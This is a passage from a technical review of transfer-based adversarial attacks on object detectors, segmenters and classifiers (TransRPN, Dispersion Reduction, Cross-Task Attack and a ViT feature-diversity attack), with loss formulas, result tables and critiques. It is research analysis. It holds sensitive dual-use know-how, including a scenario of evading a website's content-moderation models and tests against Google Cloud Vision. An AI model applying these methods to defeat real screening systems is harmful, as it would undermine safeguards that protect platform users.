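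An attacker doesn't have to go through that point, however. *DetectorDetective*, by Vellaichamy, Hull and colleagues, presents a tool that shows a Faster R-CNN's internal maps for a clean image and a PGD-perturbed one side by side, and describes three examples. In a picture of a kite, the RPN's map of likely objects responds only at the kite when the image is clean, but all over the sky after the attack, and the detector reports objects that aren't there. In a picture of a train, the early feature maps barely change while the offset maps tilt, and the box ends up in the wrong place. In a picture of a bear, the RPN still finds one large central object in its coarse map, but a finer map responds less to the lower half of the face, and the detector outputs "dog".

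Three chosen images don't show how common each pattern is. The bear image shows that a detector can fail with its proposals largely intact, which is the kind of failure DAG is designed to cause. In the kite image, the feature maps that feed the RPN were already scattered, so the bad proposals seem to result from damage earlier in the network.

That upstream part probably limits transfer. Many detectors use the same RPN design, but each trains its own copy on top of its own backbone, and the two output layers that R-AP attacks are a small addition to a deep network. The gradient passes through the whole backbone to reach the pixels, so the resulting perturbation is tailored to that backbone as well as to those scores and offsets. A different backbone turns the same pixels into different features, and the RPN on top of it may hardly react.

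The optimisation doesn't help transfer either. DAG and R-AP both follow the source model's gradient at each step, without the momentum that helps attacks transfer between classifiers. Neither favours changes that would also disturb a second model, except by adding up separately computed changes afterwards. In their 2021 follow-up, Li and colleagues argued that attacks using losses on the RPN's scores and boxes transfer poorly because they overfit to the RPN, and moved the loss to the feature maps inside it.

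## Attacking the feature maps of a region proposal network

TransRPN (Li et al., December 2021) perturbs an image to push its feature maps away from the clean image's at several layers before the output of the region proposal network (RPN). One of the paper's experiments changes only the loss, which few papers on feature losses do.

### The cosine loss

Li and colleagues use three layers of the source model. In VGG-16 these are the last convolutional layers of the third, fourth and fifth blocks, and in a ResNet they are the outputs of the first three residual blocks. The attacker writes out each layer's whole feature map as one long vector, fᵢ for the clean image and f′ᵢ for the perturbed one, and minimises

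$$L_f = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\frac{f_i \cdot f'_i}{\lVert f_i\rVert\,\lVert f'_i\rVert}$$

Each fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

Suppose a feature map holds only two numbers, and the clean image gives f = (3, 4), a vector of length 5. If the perturbation changes f to (4, 3), the cosine is (3·4 + 4·3)/(5·5) = 0.96, and if it changes f to (5, 0), the cosine is 15/25 = 0.6. Doubling both numbers to (6, 8) leaves the cosine at 1, although the squared distance from the clean vector is 25. The loss therefore favors changes in the features' relative strength and is unaffected by uniform scaling. It also gives the three layers equal weight, whereas a sum of squared distances could let the layer with the largest numbers dominate.

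The update is MI-FGSM's momentum rule with a minus sign. The decay factor is 0.5, the step size is one grey level, the budget ε is 15, and the attack runs for at most 20 steps.

When the perturbation exceeds the budget, the published algorithm stops and returns the image from the previous step, rather than projecting the perturbation back into the budget. A pixel that moves in the same direction at every step exceeds the budget of 15 at the sixteenth step, and one such pixel stops the attack on the whole image. Most runs therefore probably end after about 15 steps, with many pixels still well inside the budget. Li and colleagues found that extra steps stopped helping at about 20, and attributed this to the exhausted budget.

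### Starting where the gradient is zero

The algorithm starts from the clean image itself, where the cosine loss, like the squared distance, has no slope. In the two-number example, the loss depends only on the angle θ between the vectors, and the slope of cos θ is −sin θ. That is −0.28 at (4, 3), about 16 degrees from the clean vector, but exactly zero at the clean vector. The full gradient with respect to the perturbed features gives the same result:

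$$\nabla_{f'}\cos(f, f') = \frac{f}{\lVert f\rVert\,\lVert f'\rVert} - \cos(f,f')\,\frac{f'}{\lVert f'\rVert^2}$$

When f′ = f, the two terms cancel, so the gradient with respect to the features is zero. The gradient with respect to the pixels is then also zero, because the chain rule includes the feature gradient as a factor.

The momentum rule adds to the problem because it divides the gradient by the sum of its absolute values. Both are zero at the clean image, so the first step is undefined in exact arithmetic.

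In practice, rounding error can start the attack. In single precision, the cosine of a vector with itself may come out as 0.9999999, so the two terms leave a tiny residue. The division scales that residue up to normal size, and the sign function turns it into a full step of one grey level. This first step is close to arbitrary, but from the second step on the two images differ and the gradient is real. With a decay factor of 0.5, the residue's weight in the momentum falls to about 3% after five more steps. If the terms cancelled exactly everywhere, the division would return "not a number" and the attack would fail.

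A random start is the more dependable solution. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018), in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*, added random noise to the image before their first gradient step for this reason. The problem arose earlier outside object detection. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017) describes a training method that searches for the small input change that most alters a classifier's output, and *Cosine-Distance Virtual Adversarial Training for Semi-Supervised Speaker-Discriminative Acoustic Embeddings* (2020) applies it to a cosine distance between voice features. Both start the search from a random vector because the gradient at zero change is zero.

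They also give a reason to expect that a random start costs little. For a small perturbation r, the cosine loss is roughly

$$L_f \approx 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,r^{\top} H r$$

where the matrix H describes how strongly each direction of pixel change turns the features. The gradient at r is −Hr, so even a random r gives a gradient that leans towards the directions that turn the features most. Repeating the multiplication by H, a procedure called power iteration, leads to the single most damaging direction. *Virtual Adversarial Training* found that one round was enough for good results on its benchmarks. TransRPN takes the sign of the gradient, so its steps aren't exactly power iteration, but it should likewise find a useful direction after a step or two.

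TransRPN did move in the experiments, so something must have broken the tie. The paper links to other groups' code but not its own, so it is unclear whether the implementation relied on rounding error or included noise that the published algorithm omits. Anyone reimplementing the attack should add the noise.

### How far the perturbations carried

Li and colleagues computed perturbations on four source networks and tested them on nine detectors, using 1,000 random images from the COCO validation set. The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, on a scale of 0 to 1. The last four columns correspond to the four source networks.

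| Target | Clean | Random noise | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-152 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| SSD, VGG-16 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
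| SSD, ResNet-50 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| SSD, MobileNet | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| YOLOv2, MobileNet | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Transfer among the Faster R-CNNs is nearly complete, whatever the backbone. By contrast, an R-AP perturbation from VGG-16 left the ResNet-50 detector with four fifths of its score. Transfer to the one-stage detectors is weaker and depends on the source backbone. The VGG-16 perturbation removes 62% to 89% of their mAP, while those from the ResNets remove 26% to 59%.

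Surprisingly, the weakest result in the table is for the SSD with a ResNet-50 backbone. The ResNet-50 perturbation removes only 26% of its score, but 87% of the score of the Faster R-CNN with VGG-16. Here, sharing a detector type helped the attack transfer much more than sharing a backbone architecture.

Image size may explain part of this. SSD resizes its input to a fixed, fairly small size, which blurs a perturbation that the attacker computed at full resolution. In another test, on 224 by 224 images, the VGG-16 perturbation removed 79% of the ResNet-50 SSD's score, up from 62% at full size. This is consistent with an effect of image size, but shrinking the images also makes the objects harder to find. The SSD's backbone may also have learned different features in training.

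Li and colleagues suggest that ResNets are worse sources because their skip connections make the gradient less general. This may be true of their attack, but it doesn't hold for attacks on detectors in general. *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection* (2022) tested perturbations from three detectors on nine models and found that those from ResNet-based detectors worked against most of them. The choice of layers could also matter, because the TransRPN experiments change the backbone and the attacked layers together.

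### Changing only the loss

The ablation compares the feature loss with two losses on the RPN's output. The confidence loss lowers the scores of proposals that overlap a real object with an IoU above 0.5. The shape loss pushes the offsets of the same proposals away from their correct values. Source, budget and update rule stay the same. These are the results with the VGG-16 source:

| Loss | Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 (source) | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | SSD, VGG-16 | SSD, ResNet-50 | YOLOv3 |
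|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Confidence | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Shape | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Confidence + shape | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Feature | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Feature + shape | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Feature + confidence | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

All the losses destroy the source detector, but the feature loss transfers to other models much better than the RPN losses do. With a VGG-16 source and a ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN target, the confidence loss leaves an mAP of 0.36, the shape loss 0.22 and the feature loss 0.02. With a ResNet-50 source and a VGG-16 target, the figures are 0.40, 0.38 and 0.06. Across the four sources, the feature loss alone beats both of the others in all 32 pairs where the target differs from the source.

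This is some of the best evidence for the shared-feature hypothesis, because every attack in the table uses momentum, so momentum can't explain the gap. The gradient of the confidence loss also doesn't fade once the source detector fails. With respect to a proposal's raw score, that gradient is 1 − s, which grows as the score s falls.

However, the ablation compares the feature loss only with losses on the RPN's output, not with a loss on the final classes and boxes. *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack* (2022) includes a comparison of that kind, and its feature attack did no better than the box attacks on any detector. Attacking the intermediate features of a ResNet-50 backbone left ATSS, YOLOv3 and FCOS at 0.51, 0.43 and 0.51 mAP. One attack on the box loss left them at 0.48, 0.43 and 0.48, and another left them at 0.39, 0.40 and 0.42. The two papers don't contradict each other, because this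 feature attack used a different loss from TransRPN's and the box attacks used techniques designed to improve transfer. But the results do show that a feature loss isn't always more effective than a loss on the detector's final output.

Mixing an RPN loss into the plain feature loss never improved transfer and usually weakened it. Li and colleagues explain that the added loss diverts part of the gradient. How much it diverts depends on the relative size of the two gradients, and the formula for the shape loss makes that size peculiar:

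$$L_s = \exp\{-S\}, \qquad \nabla L_s = -e^{-S}\,\nabla S$$

S is the sum of the squared offset errors over the selected proposals. If 100 proposals each have a squared error of 0.1, S is 10 and the gradient shrinks by a factor of about 20,000. This doesn't matter when the attacker uses the shape loss alone, because the momentum rule rescales the gradient, but if the attacker adds the shape loss to another loss, it contributes almost nothing.

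The published numbers fit this explanation. Adding the shape loss to the confidence loss changes mAP by at most 0.01 in all 36 combinations of source and target, even though the shape loss is the stronger of the two by itself. In R-AP the shape loss probably outweighed the label loss, whereas here the confidence loss seems to have outweighed the shape loss. Adding the shape loss to the feature loss makes the attack slightly weaker, which may be due to the first few steps, when S is still small and the feature gradient is at or near zero. So the mixing results show that one unbalanced sum works badly, but a carefully weighted sum might do better. Adding the shape loss did help slightly in one variant of the attack, which also used random resizing and a mixture of optimisation schemes. With the VGG-16 source, it lowered the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN's mAP from 0.10 to 0.08.

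Randomly resizing and padding the image at each step, which often improves transfer between classifiers, weakened the attack in most cases. With the VGG-16 source, it raised the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN's mAP from 0.02 to 0.11 and the source detector's from 0.00 to 0.03. Li and colleagues attribute this to detectors being more complicated than classifiers. A simpler reason may be that the attack ran for only a few steps. Random resizing makes the gradient vary from step to step, so more pixels reverse direction, and with steps of one grey level they may end up close to their original values.

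### Is the RPN a common bottleneck?

Li and colleagues chose the RPN as their source because they saw it as a bottleneck common to most detectors. Faster R-CNN contains an RPN, and SSD and YOLO resemble one because they also predict scores and box adjustments in a single pass. On this view, a perturbation that disrupts an RPN should disrupt all of these detectors.

The attack itself gives this argument little support. Li and colleagues use "RPN" for the whole network from the pixels to the proposals, but in the detector of Ren and colleagues, the layers that TransRPN attacks belong to the backbone, which the RPN shares with the detection head. TransRPN measures its loss before the RPN's own layers and backpropagates from there to the pixels, so the weights of the RPN's own layers don't affect the perturbation.

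The confidence and shape losses pass through the RPN's own layers, and they transferred much worse. If the common weakness were in those layers, one would expect these losses to transfer better.

The RPN can still contribute indirectly, because training it together with the detector changes the backbone's weights, perhaps strengthening the features that detectors use to find objects. To test this, one could run the same cosine loss on the same three layers of a VGG-16 trained only to classify ImageNet images, with the same attack images, perturbation budget and number of steps. If the perturbations transferred equally well, detection training would add nothing to transfer. If they transferred worse, repeating the attack on the VGG-16 backbone of an SSD would show whether the benefit came from the RPN or from detection training in general. The paper includes neither experiment.

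*A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2020) is a partial substitute. It maximised the distance between clean and perturbed features in a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, with no RPN and no detection training. With a budget of 16, the perturbations lowered RetinaNet's mAP from 53.78 to 5.16 and Mask R-CNN's from 59.5 to 9.7.

Mask R-CNN allows a rough comparison because both groups also scored its masks at an IoU of 0.5. The classifier's perturbations cut the mask score from 0.568 to 0.088, a loss of 85%. TransRPN's cut it from 0.54 to 0.02, a loss of 96%. An attack can therefore do most of this damage without using an RPN. Detection training could explain the remaining difference, but so could TransRPN's use of three layers, its momentum, or differences between the two Mask R-CNNs.

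*Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* (2023) is more favourable to RPNs. It found that perturbations from two-stage detectors transferred better than those from other detectors, and attributed this to the better candidate boxes those detectors provide. Better boxes could help an attack whose loss uses them, but TransRPN's loss doesn't.

### Comparisons with other attacks

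On the VOC 2007 test set, with VGG-16 in both detectors, Li and colleagues compared TransRPN with DAG and with UEA, which trains a generator network to produce perturbations. All three lowered the source Faster R-CNN's score from 0.70 to about 0.05. SSD's score fell from 0.68 on clean images to 0.64 with DAG, 0.26 with TransRPN and 0.20 with UEA. UEA transferred slightly better than TransRPN, but it requires training the generator first. DAG's perturbations are much smaller, which makes the wide gap between it and the other two methods less informative than it seems.

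The other attack compared with TransRPN is Dispersion Reduction, which is designed to flatten the values in one feature map of an ImageNet classifier (Lu, Jia and colleagues, 2019, *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*). On 224 by 224 images, the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN scored 0.28 without an attack, 0.17 under Dispersion Reduction and 0.02 under TransRPN. YOLOv3 scored 0.18, 0.06 and 0.03, respectively.

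TransRPN outperforms Dispersion Reduction on all nine detectors, but the two attacks differ in their loss, the training of their source model and their number of steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one of these. Li and colleagues ran Dispersion Reduction for 1,000 steps and TransRPN for at most 20, and they present this as an advantage in speed. In their own experiments with Dispersion Reduction, Lu and colleagues used 100 steps and got good results with as few as 20, so the difference in speed is probably much smaller than the step counts suggest.

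TransRPN's advantage over Dispersion Reduction is largest on the Faster R-CNNs, where TransRPN removes at least 89% of the score and Dispersion Reduction removes at most 45%. On the SSDs and YOLOs, TransRPN removes 79% to 86% and Dispersion Reduction removes 58% to 67%. A better loss alone would not obviously explain why TransRPN's lead is concentrated on the detector type it used as a source. Training the backbone inside a Faster R-CNN may therefore help against other Faster R-CNNs, without making the RPN a weakness that all detectors share.

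Li and colleagues also list as an advantage that an RPN accepts images of any size, whereas they had to fix the size at 224 by 224 for Dispersion Reduction. But a classifier like VGG-16 needs a fixed input size only because of its final fully connected layers. A feature loss uses only the convolutional layers before them, which accept any size.

### Segmentation, image processing and the "real-world API"

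The VGG-16 perturbations also worked on instance segmentation. Li and colleagues report a fall from 0.49 to 0.07 on YOLACT, in addition to the fall from 0.54 to 0.02 on Mask R-CNN. The YOLACT result is more informative because YOLACT has no RPN, while Mask R-CNN is closely related to the source model.

Li and colleagues then checked whether ordinary image processing removes the perturbation. They shrank the attacked images to between 75% and 100% of their original size and padded them with zeros, but detection recovered only slightly. They also compressed the images at quality settings from 100 down to 20. At the lowest setting, mAP under the VGG-16 perturbation stayed below 0.25. They call this recovery slight too, but several of the detectors had started below 0.05, so a rise to nearly 0.25 would be considerable.

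Neither test has a baseline, since the reported curves don't show how the same processing affects detection on clean images. Naseer and colleagues included one in 2018 and found that JPEG compression at quality 20 hurt detection on clean images and didn't counter the attack. RetinaNet's mAP fell from 53.78 to 40.04 on clean images and from 5.16 to 4.58 on images attacked with a budget of 16.

In their last experiment, Li and colleagues attacked Detectron2, which they call a "real-world API" although it is an open-source library from Facebook that anyone can download together with its trained models. They ran its Mask R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, took the model's output on the clean images as the correct answer, and counted a detection as correct if its IoU with that answer was above 0.5. Accuracy fell to zero for both boxes and masks. This is a strong result on another public Mask R-CNN,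 a type of model they had already successfully attacked, but they did not test a remote commercial service whose model and image processing are hidden from the attacker. Lu and colleagues had run tests of that kind against Google Cloud Vision in 2019.

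## Attacking features without knowing the target's task

TransRPN requires a copy of a detector, even though its loss uses only the detector's backbone. Other attacks instead compute the perturbation on an image classifier or a publicly available general-purpose network, with a loss that uses no labels. The same perturbed image might then fool a classifier, a detector and a segmentation model.

In *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) consider a practical case in which a website screens uploaded pictures with several models at once, for instance one that recognises explicit images and another that reads text to find suspicious web addresses. Someone who wants to keep a banned advertisement online has to get past all of them. The review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026)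 calls transfer to a new domain, where both the task and the content change, the most challenging setting.

### Flattening a feature map

Jia and colleagues called their attack Dispersion Reduction (DR), and Lu and colleagues tested it more widely later in 2019. The idea comes from photography. Objects are hard to make out in a photograph with low contrast, so DR lowers the "contrast" of a feature map in the hope that later layers will have little to work with. It measures contrast as the standard deviation of all n numbers in the map:

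$$\mathrm{Std}(a) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - \bar a)^2}$$

At each step, the attacker runs the current image through the source classifier up to one chosen layer, computes the standard deviation of that layer's output, and changes the pixels in the direction that lowers it. The attacker then projects the image back into the budget, as in PGD. Lu and colleagues used 100 steps, a step size of 4 and a budget of 16.

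Suppose the layer outputs only four numbers, a = (1, 1, 1, 5), with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The slope of the standard deviation with respect to each number is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{Std}(a)}{\partial a_i} = \frac{a_i - \bar a}{(n-1)\,\mathrm{Std}(a)}$$

which is −1/6 for each of the ones and 1/2 for the five. A step of size 3 against this slope gives (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 3.5). The mean is still 2, but the standard deviation has halved to 1. The five moved three times as far as the ones did, so DR mostly suppresses the strongest responses. The slope is also non-zero at the clean image, so DR doesn't need the random start that distance and cosine losses need.

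Xie and colleagues tested whether DAG transferred between detection and segmentation in 2017, before Lu and colleagues presented DR as the first cross-task attack. In 2018, Naseer and colleagues published a label-free feature attack on classifiers, detectors and segmentation models. It uses the same layer of VGG-16 as DR, the last convolution of the third block, but pushes the feature map away from its clean value in whatever direction works best, while DR always pushes it towards a flat map.

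Naseer and colleagues also had some evidence that feature distortion matters for transfer. When they ran I-FGSM on Inception v3 for more steps, the distortion shrank and the images fooled Inception v4 less often. Adding momentum maintained the distortion. This is only a correlation, but it gave them a reason to maximise distortion directly.

### Why flattening might work, and when it doesn't

Lu and colleagues support DR with a simplified model in which everything after the attacked layer is one linear map. The score of the correct class c is then y_c = w_c · a, where w_c holds the weights for that class. A small step of size α against the slope changes the score by

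$$\Delta y_c = -\alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w_c, a)}{\mathrm{Std}(a)}$$

Lu and colleagues print an extra positive factor, which doesn't affect the sign. For a correctly classified image, y_c is larger than the other scores. From this they conclude that w_c and a are aligned and have a positive covariance, and therefore that the score must fall. They add that y_c could be any activation useful for any task, which would make the attack work on any task.

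The weak point is the step from a large score to a positive covariance. The score splits into two parts:

$$w_c \cdot a = (n-1)\,\mathrm{Cov}(w_c, a) + n\,\bar w_c\,\bar a$$

A score can be large because of the second part, which depends only on the two means, while the covariance is zero or negative. Here are two invented classes for the four numbers above:

| Weights | Score | From covariance | From means | Score after the step |
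|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (0, 0, 0, 2) | 10 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| B: (3, 3, 3, 1) | 14 | −6 | 20 | 17 |

Class B has the higher score, so the classifier picks it. The DR step raises B's score to 17 and lowers the other class's to 7, which increases the classifier's confidence in its original answer. If the attacker could flatten the map completely, B would score 20 and the other class 4.

Class A is probably more typical, because a network that uses a strong response as evidence for a class tends to give it a large weight. This tendency is weaker than the guarantee that Lu and colleagues describe. They also assume that the attacker can change each feature freely, but the attacker can only change pixels, and in VGG-16 another nine layers of weights follow the attacked one. The case for DR therefore rests on the experiments.

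### Results on detectors

Lu and colleagues computed perturbations on three ImageNet classifiers (VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152) and tested them on five detectors (YOLOv3, RetinaNet, SSD, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN). They used 1,000 validation images each from COCO and PASCAL VOC 2012, giving 30 combinations of classifier, detector and dataset. Dispersion reduction (DR) lowered average mAP to 12.8, compared with 16.7 for the best baseline, and was the most effective attack in 25 of the 30 combinations.

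The baselines all raise the classification loss of the source model. DIM adds random resizing and padding to MI-FGSM, and TI-DIM also averages the gradient over shifted copies of the image. Lu and colleagues ran each baseline twice, once with its default 20 steps and once with DR's 100 steps and larger step size. The figure of 16.7 is the average of both runs. Averaging their published results separately gives a different picture:

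| Attack | mAP left, 20 steps | mAP left, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 31.5 | 20.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 27.1 | 18.5 |
| DIM | 20.6 | 16.6 |
| TI-DIM | 18.7 | 14.7 |
| DR | | 12.8 |

DR's lead over TI-DIM shrank from 3.9 points to about 2 when both took 100 steps. The longer runs improved plain PGD by almost 11 points. Dong and colleagues found the opposite between classifiers, where iterating made a plain attack overfit and transfer less well. Lu and colleagues saw no such overfitting when the targets were detectors, even at 500 steps.

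The fairest test of the feature loss compares DR with PGD at 100 steps, because neither uses momentum or random transformations. Replacing the classification loss with the feature loss lowered the remaining mAP from 20.7 to 12.8. This supports the shared-feature hypothesis, although the published DR algorithm subtracts the gradient itself, while PGD uses only its sign. The transformations in TI-DIM closed most of the gap without changing the classification loss.

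DR's results also differed greatly between targets, which the overall average doesn't show. DR left YOLOv3 with an average of 32.3 and the other four detectors with 7.9. All five combinations in which DR did worse than a baseline were on YOLOv3. YOLOv3 was the only target with a DarkNet-53 backbone, but it also differs from the others in its head and training, so the backbone may not be the reason.

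VGG-16 was the best source, leaving an average of 9.8, followed by ResNet-152 with 11.1 and Inception-v3 with 17.5. On the COCO images, the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN scored 2.3 under the ResNet-152 perturbation and 2.5 under the VGG-16 one, so using a source from the same family as the target's backbone made almost no difference.

DR also reduced the average mean IoU of two segmentation models, DeepLabv3 and FCN, to 20.0, compared with 25.9 for DIM, the best baseline. It was the strongest attack in 11 of 12 combinations. The baseline figure again combines 20-step and 100-step runs.

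### Which layer to flatten

Jia and colleagues compared a shallow, a middle and a deep layer of two source models, using 1,000 ImageNet images. The table gives the accuracy of two classifiers and the mAP of two detectors under attack.

| Source layer | Inception-v3 | DenseNet | RetinaNet | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, shallow | 52.5 | 29.3 | 31.8 | 42.3 |
| VGG-16, middle | 28.7 | 34.6 | 18.3 | 33.8 |
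| VGG-16, deep | 35.5 | 44.8 | 34.0 | 41.5 |
| ResNet-152, shallow | 53.7 | 63.1 | 28.3 | 57.3 |
| ResNet-152, middle | 25.8 | 34.7 | 29.5 | 41.6 |
| ResNet-152, deep | 28.4 | 41.5 | 20.5 | 38.5 |

Lu and colleagues concluded that middle layers are best for both tasks. With VGG-16 as the source, this holds for every target except DenseNet. But with ResNet-152, attacking the deep layer did more damage to both detectors, lowering RetinaNet's score to 20.5, compared with 29.5 for the middle layer. They still used the middle layer of ResNet-152, so their results from that source may understate how much DR can harm detectors.

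Lu and colleagues also measured how much the standard deviation fell at each layer of VGG-16, and found the largest drop in the middle layers. They reason that the pixel budget limits how much an attacker can flatten the early layers, while the values near the output are already fairly flat. An attacker could therefore choose the layer with the largest drop on the source model, without access to any target.

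### A commercial service

Both DR papers include the same test of Google Cloud Vision on 100 ImageNet images, with the service's output on the clean images treated as correct. With VGG-16 as the source model, DR lowered image-label accuracy from 100% to 23%, compared with 41% for MI-FGSM and 39% for DIM. Object-detection mAP fell from 100 to 32.9 with DR, 42.6 with MI-FGSM, and 36.5 with DIM.

So a perturbation from a public classifier seriously degraded a commercial detector, at least in 2019. The attacks' ranking is less certain. MI-FGSM and DIM ran for only 20 steps, which was far too few in the tests on open models, and with 100 images a 3.6-point gap in mAP could easily be chance.

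### Moving the heatmap off the object

DR performed less well in later tests. In *Cross-Task Attack*, Zeng, Gong and Jiang (2024) found that it lowered the accuracy of two classifiers by an average of only 13.92 percentage points across budgets of 10 and 16. The average fall was 6.3 points at 10 and 21.6 points at 16, the budget that Lu and colleagues used.

DR also did less damage to detectors. At a budget of 16, it took a Faster R-CNN from 51.2 to 30.9, a loss of 40%. DR removed about the same share when Li and colleagues compared it with TransRPN. Lu and colleagues report no clean scores for their detectors, and detectors do poorly on the 224 by 224 images they attacked. But even if their Faster R-CNN had started from only 28, the score Li and colleagues measured at this size, the VGG-16 perturbation would have removed over 90% of it. Nothing in the three papers explains this gap.

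In place of flattening, Zeng and colleagues proposed an attack that tries to make models look at the wrong part of the picture. "Attention" here means a heatmap of the regions that influenced a model's answer, not the attention layers of a transformer. They computed the heatmaps with Grad-CAM, a standard visualisation method:

$$A(i,j) = \max\Big(0, \sum_k w_k F_k(i,j)\Big), \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F_k(u,v)}$$

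F_k(i, j) is the value of channel k at position (i, j) in the last convolutional layer, Z is the number of positions, and y^c is the model's score for class c. A channel gets a large weight w_k if raising its values would raise the score, so the heatmap is high wherever these channels respond strongly.

The attack, called the Cross-Task Attack (CTA), starts with the heatmaps of a ResNet-50 classifier, an SSD detector and a U-Net segmentation model for the same clean image. It averages the three maps and rescales the average to between 0 and 1. The target map is 1 minus the rescaled average. In a picture of a cow in a field, the cow might have a value of 0.9 in the rescaled average and 0.1 in the target, while the grass might have 0.1 in the rescaled average and 0.9 in the target.

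A separate network, the generator, then learns to turn an image into a perturbation, which the attack clips to the budget. A frozen ResNet-50 processes the perturbed image, and the loss is the mean squared difference between the resulting heatmap and the target map. Zeng and colleagues trained the generator on the VOC 2012 training images. Once trained, it needs only one pass per image and no labels. But unlike DR, CTA needs a detector and a segmentation model for training, though these need not be the targets.

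Zeng and colleagues want to move the heatmap to regions that every task ignores, but they average the three maps instead of using the highest value at each position. A region with values of 0.9, 0 and 0 averages only 0.3, so its target is 0.7 before rescaling. The loss then rewards moving the heatmap towards a region that one of the tasks relies on.

At a budget of 16, the results were as follows:

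| Attack | VGG-19, accuracy | Inception-ResNet-v2, accuracy | YOLOv3, mAP | Faster R-CNN, mAP | DeepLabv3, mIoU | FCN, mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9 | 80.8 | 59.4 | 51.2 | 76.3 | 70.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 65.7 | 72.1 | 53.7 | 44.7 | 71.2 | 64.2 |
| DR | 46.2 | 64.4 | 38.0 | 30.9 | 59.1 | 50.0 |
| Combined label-based attack | 0.7 | 0.5 | 27.1 | 18.9 | 38.1 | 29.5 |
| CTA | 7.5 | 0.5 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 32.1 | 22.7 |

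CTA did the most damage to every detector and segmentation model tested. Zeng and colleagues had trained one Faster R-CNN on perturbed images as a defence, and CTA still cut its score from 45.9 to 19.4.

The combined attack uses an ordinary classification loss with real labels, together with four published techniques for improving transfer between classifiers. On Faster R-CNN, it beat DR by 12 points and nearly matched CTA. At a budget of 10, it reduced the detector's score to 31.4, compared with 31.1 for CTA. A label-based output loss can therefore work quite well across tasks if the attacker optimises it for transfer, which weakens the claim that cross-task attacks need a special loss.

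The heatmaps' contribution to CTA is also hard to isolate. Zeng and colleagues trained the generator on images from the dataset they used to test detection and segmentation, while the rival attacks work on each image separately. The paper doesn't test the same generator trained with DR's loss, which would have separated the effect of the heatmaps from that of the generator.

### Making a transformer's tokens alike

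*Attacking Transformers with Feature Diversity Adversarial Perturbation* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that resembles DR but starts from a vision transformer (ViT). A ViT cuts the image into small squares and represents each as a vector called a patch token. Its layers repeatedly mix the tokens through attention.

Attention outputs weighted averages, so it preserves what all the tokens share and tends to shrink their differences. In deep ViTs, the tokens can become so alike that they hold little information about what is in the image and where, a problem called feature collapse. Other parts of each layer, such as the connections that add a layer's input to its output, counteract this. Gao and colleagues try to speed up the collapse.

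For n tokens z₁ to zₙ with mean z̄, they measure diversity as

$$r(z) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert z_i - \bar z\rVert^2}$$

and the attacker raises the loss

$$J = -\sum_{k}\big[\log r(z^{(k)})\big]^{\beta}$$

over several layers k, where β adjusts how strongly the loss responds to r. Suppose there are two tokens, (1, 9) and (3, 7). Their mean is (2, 8) and their diversity is 2. If both become (2, 8), the diversity is zero, although the four numbers still vary a lot. DR would go on to push the twos and eights together. The feature-diversity attack only removes the differences between places in the image.

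To choose which layers to attack, Gao and colleagues measured how similar each layer's features were to every other layer's on 50 images. The layers fell into three groups, and they attacked the middle one, usually layers 5 to 9. Early layers seemed to hold too little information about the image, and late layers too much that was specific to the model. The attack used 30 steps, a step size of 3 and a perturbation budget of 16.

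To test transfer across tasks, they computed perturbations on DeiT models, which are ViTs trained to classify ImageNet images, and applied them to four other kinds of model. Perturbations from the small DeiT lowered a DETR detector's mAP on COCO from 44.03 to 14.80, and those from the larger DeiT lowered it to 15.50. The small DeiT's perturbations also lowered the mean IoU of SegFormer, a segmentation transformer, from 78.56 to 30.22.

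DETR lost two thirds of its mAP to a perturbation crafted on a classifier, but the experiment doesn't show that the diversity loss was responsible, because Gao and colleagues ran no other attack in the cross-task tests, not even random noise. In their tests between classifiers, the diversity loss helped much less against convolutional networks than one might expect. Perturbations crafted with it on a large ViT changed ResNet-50's label for 37.3% of the images, compared with 35.0% for MI-FGSM with the usual loss.

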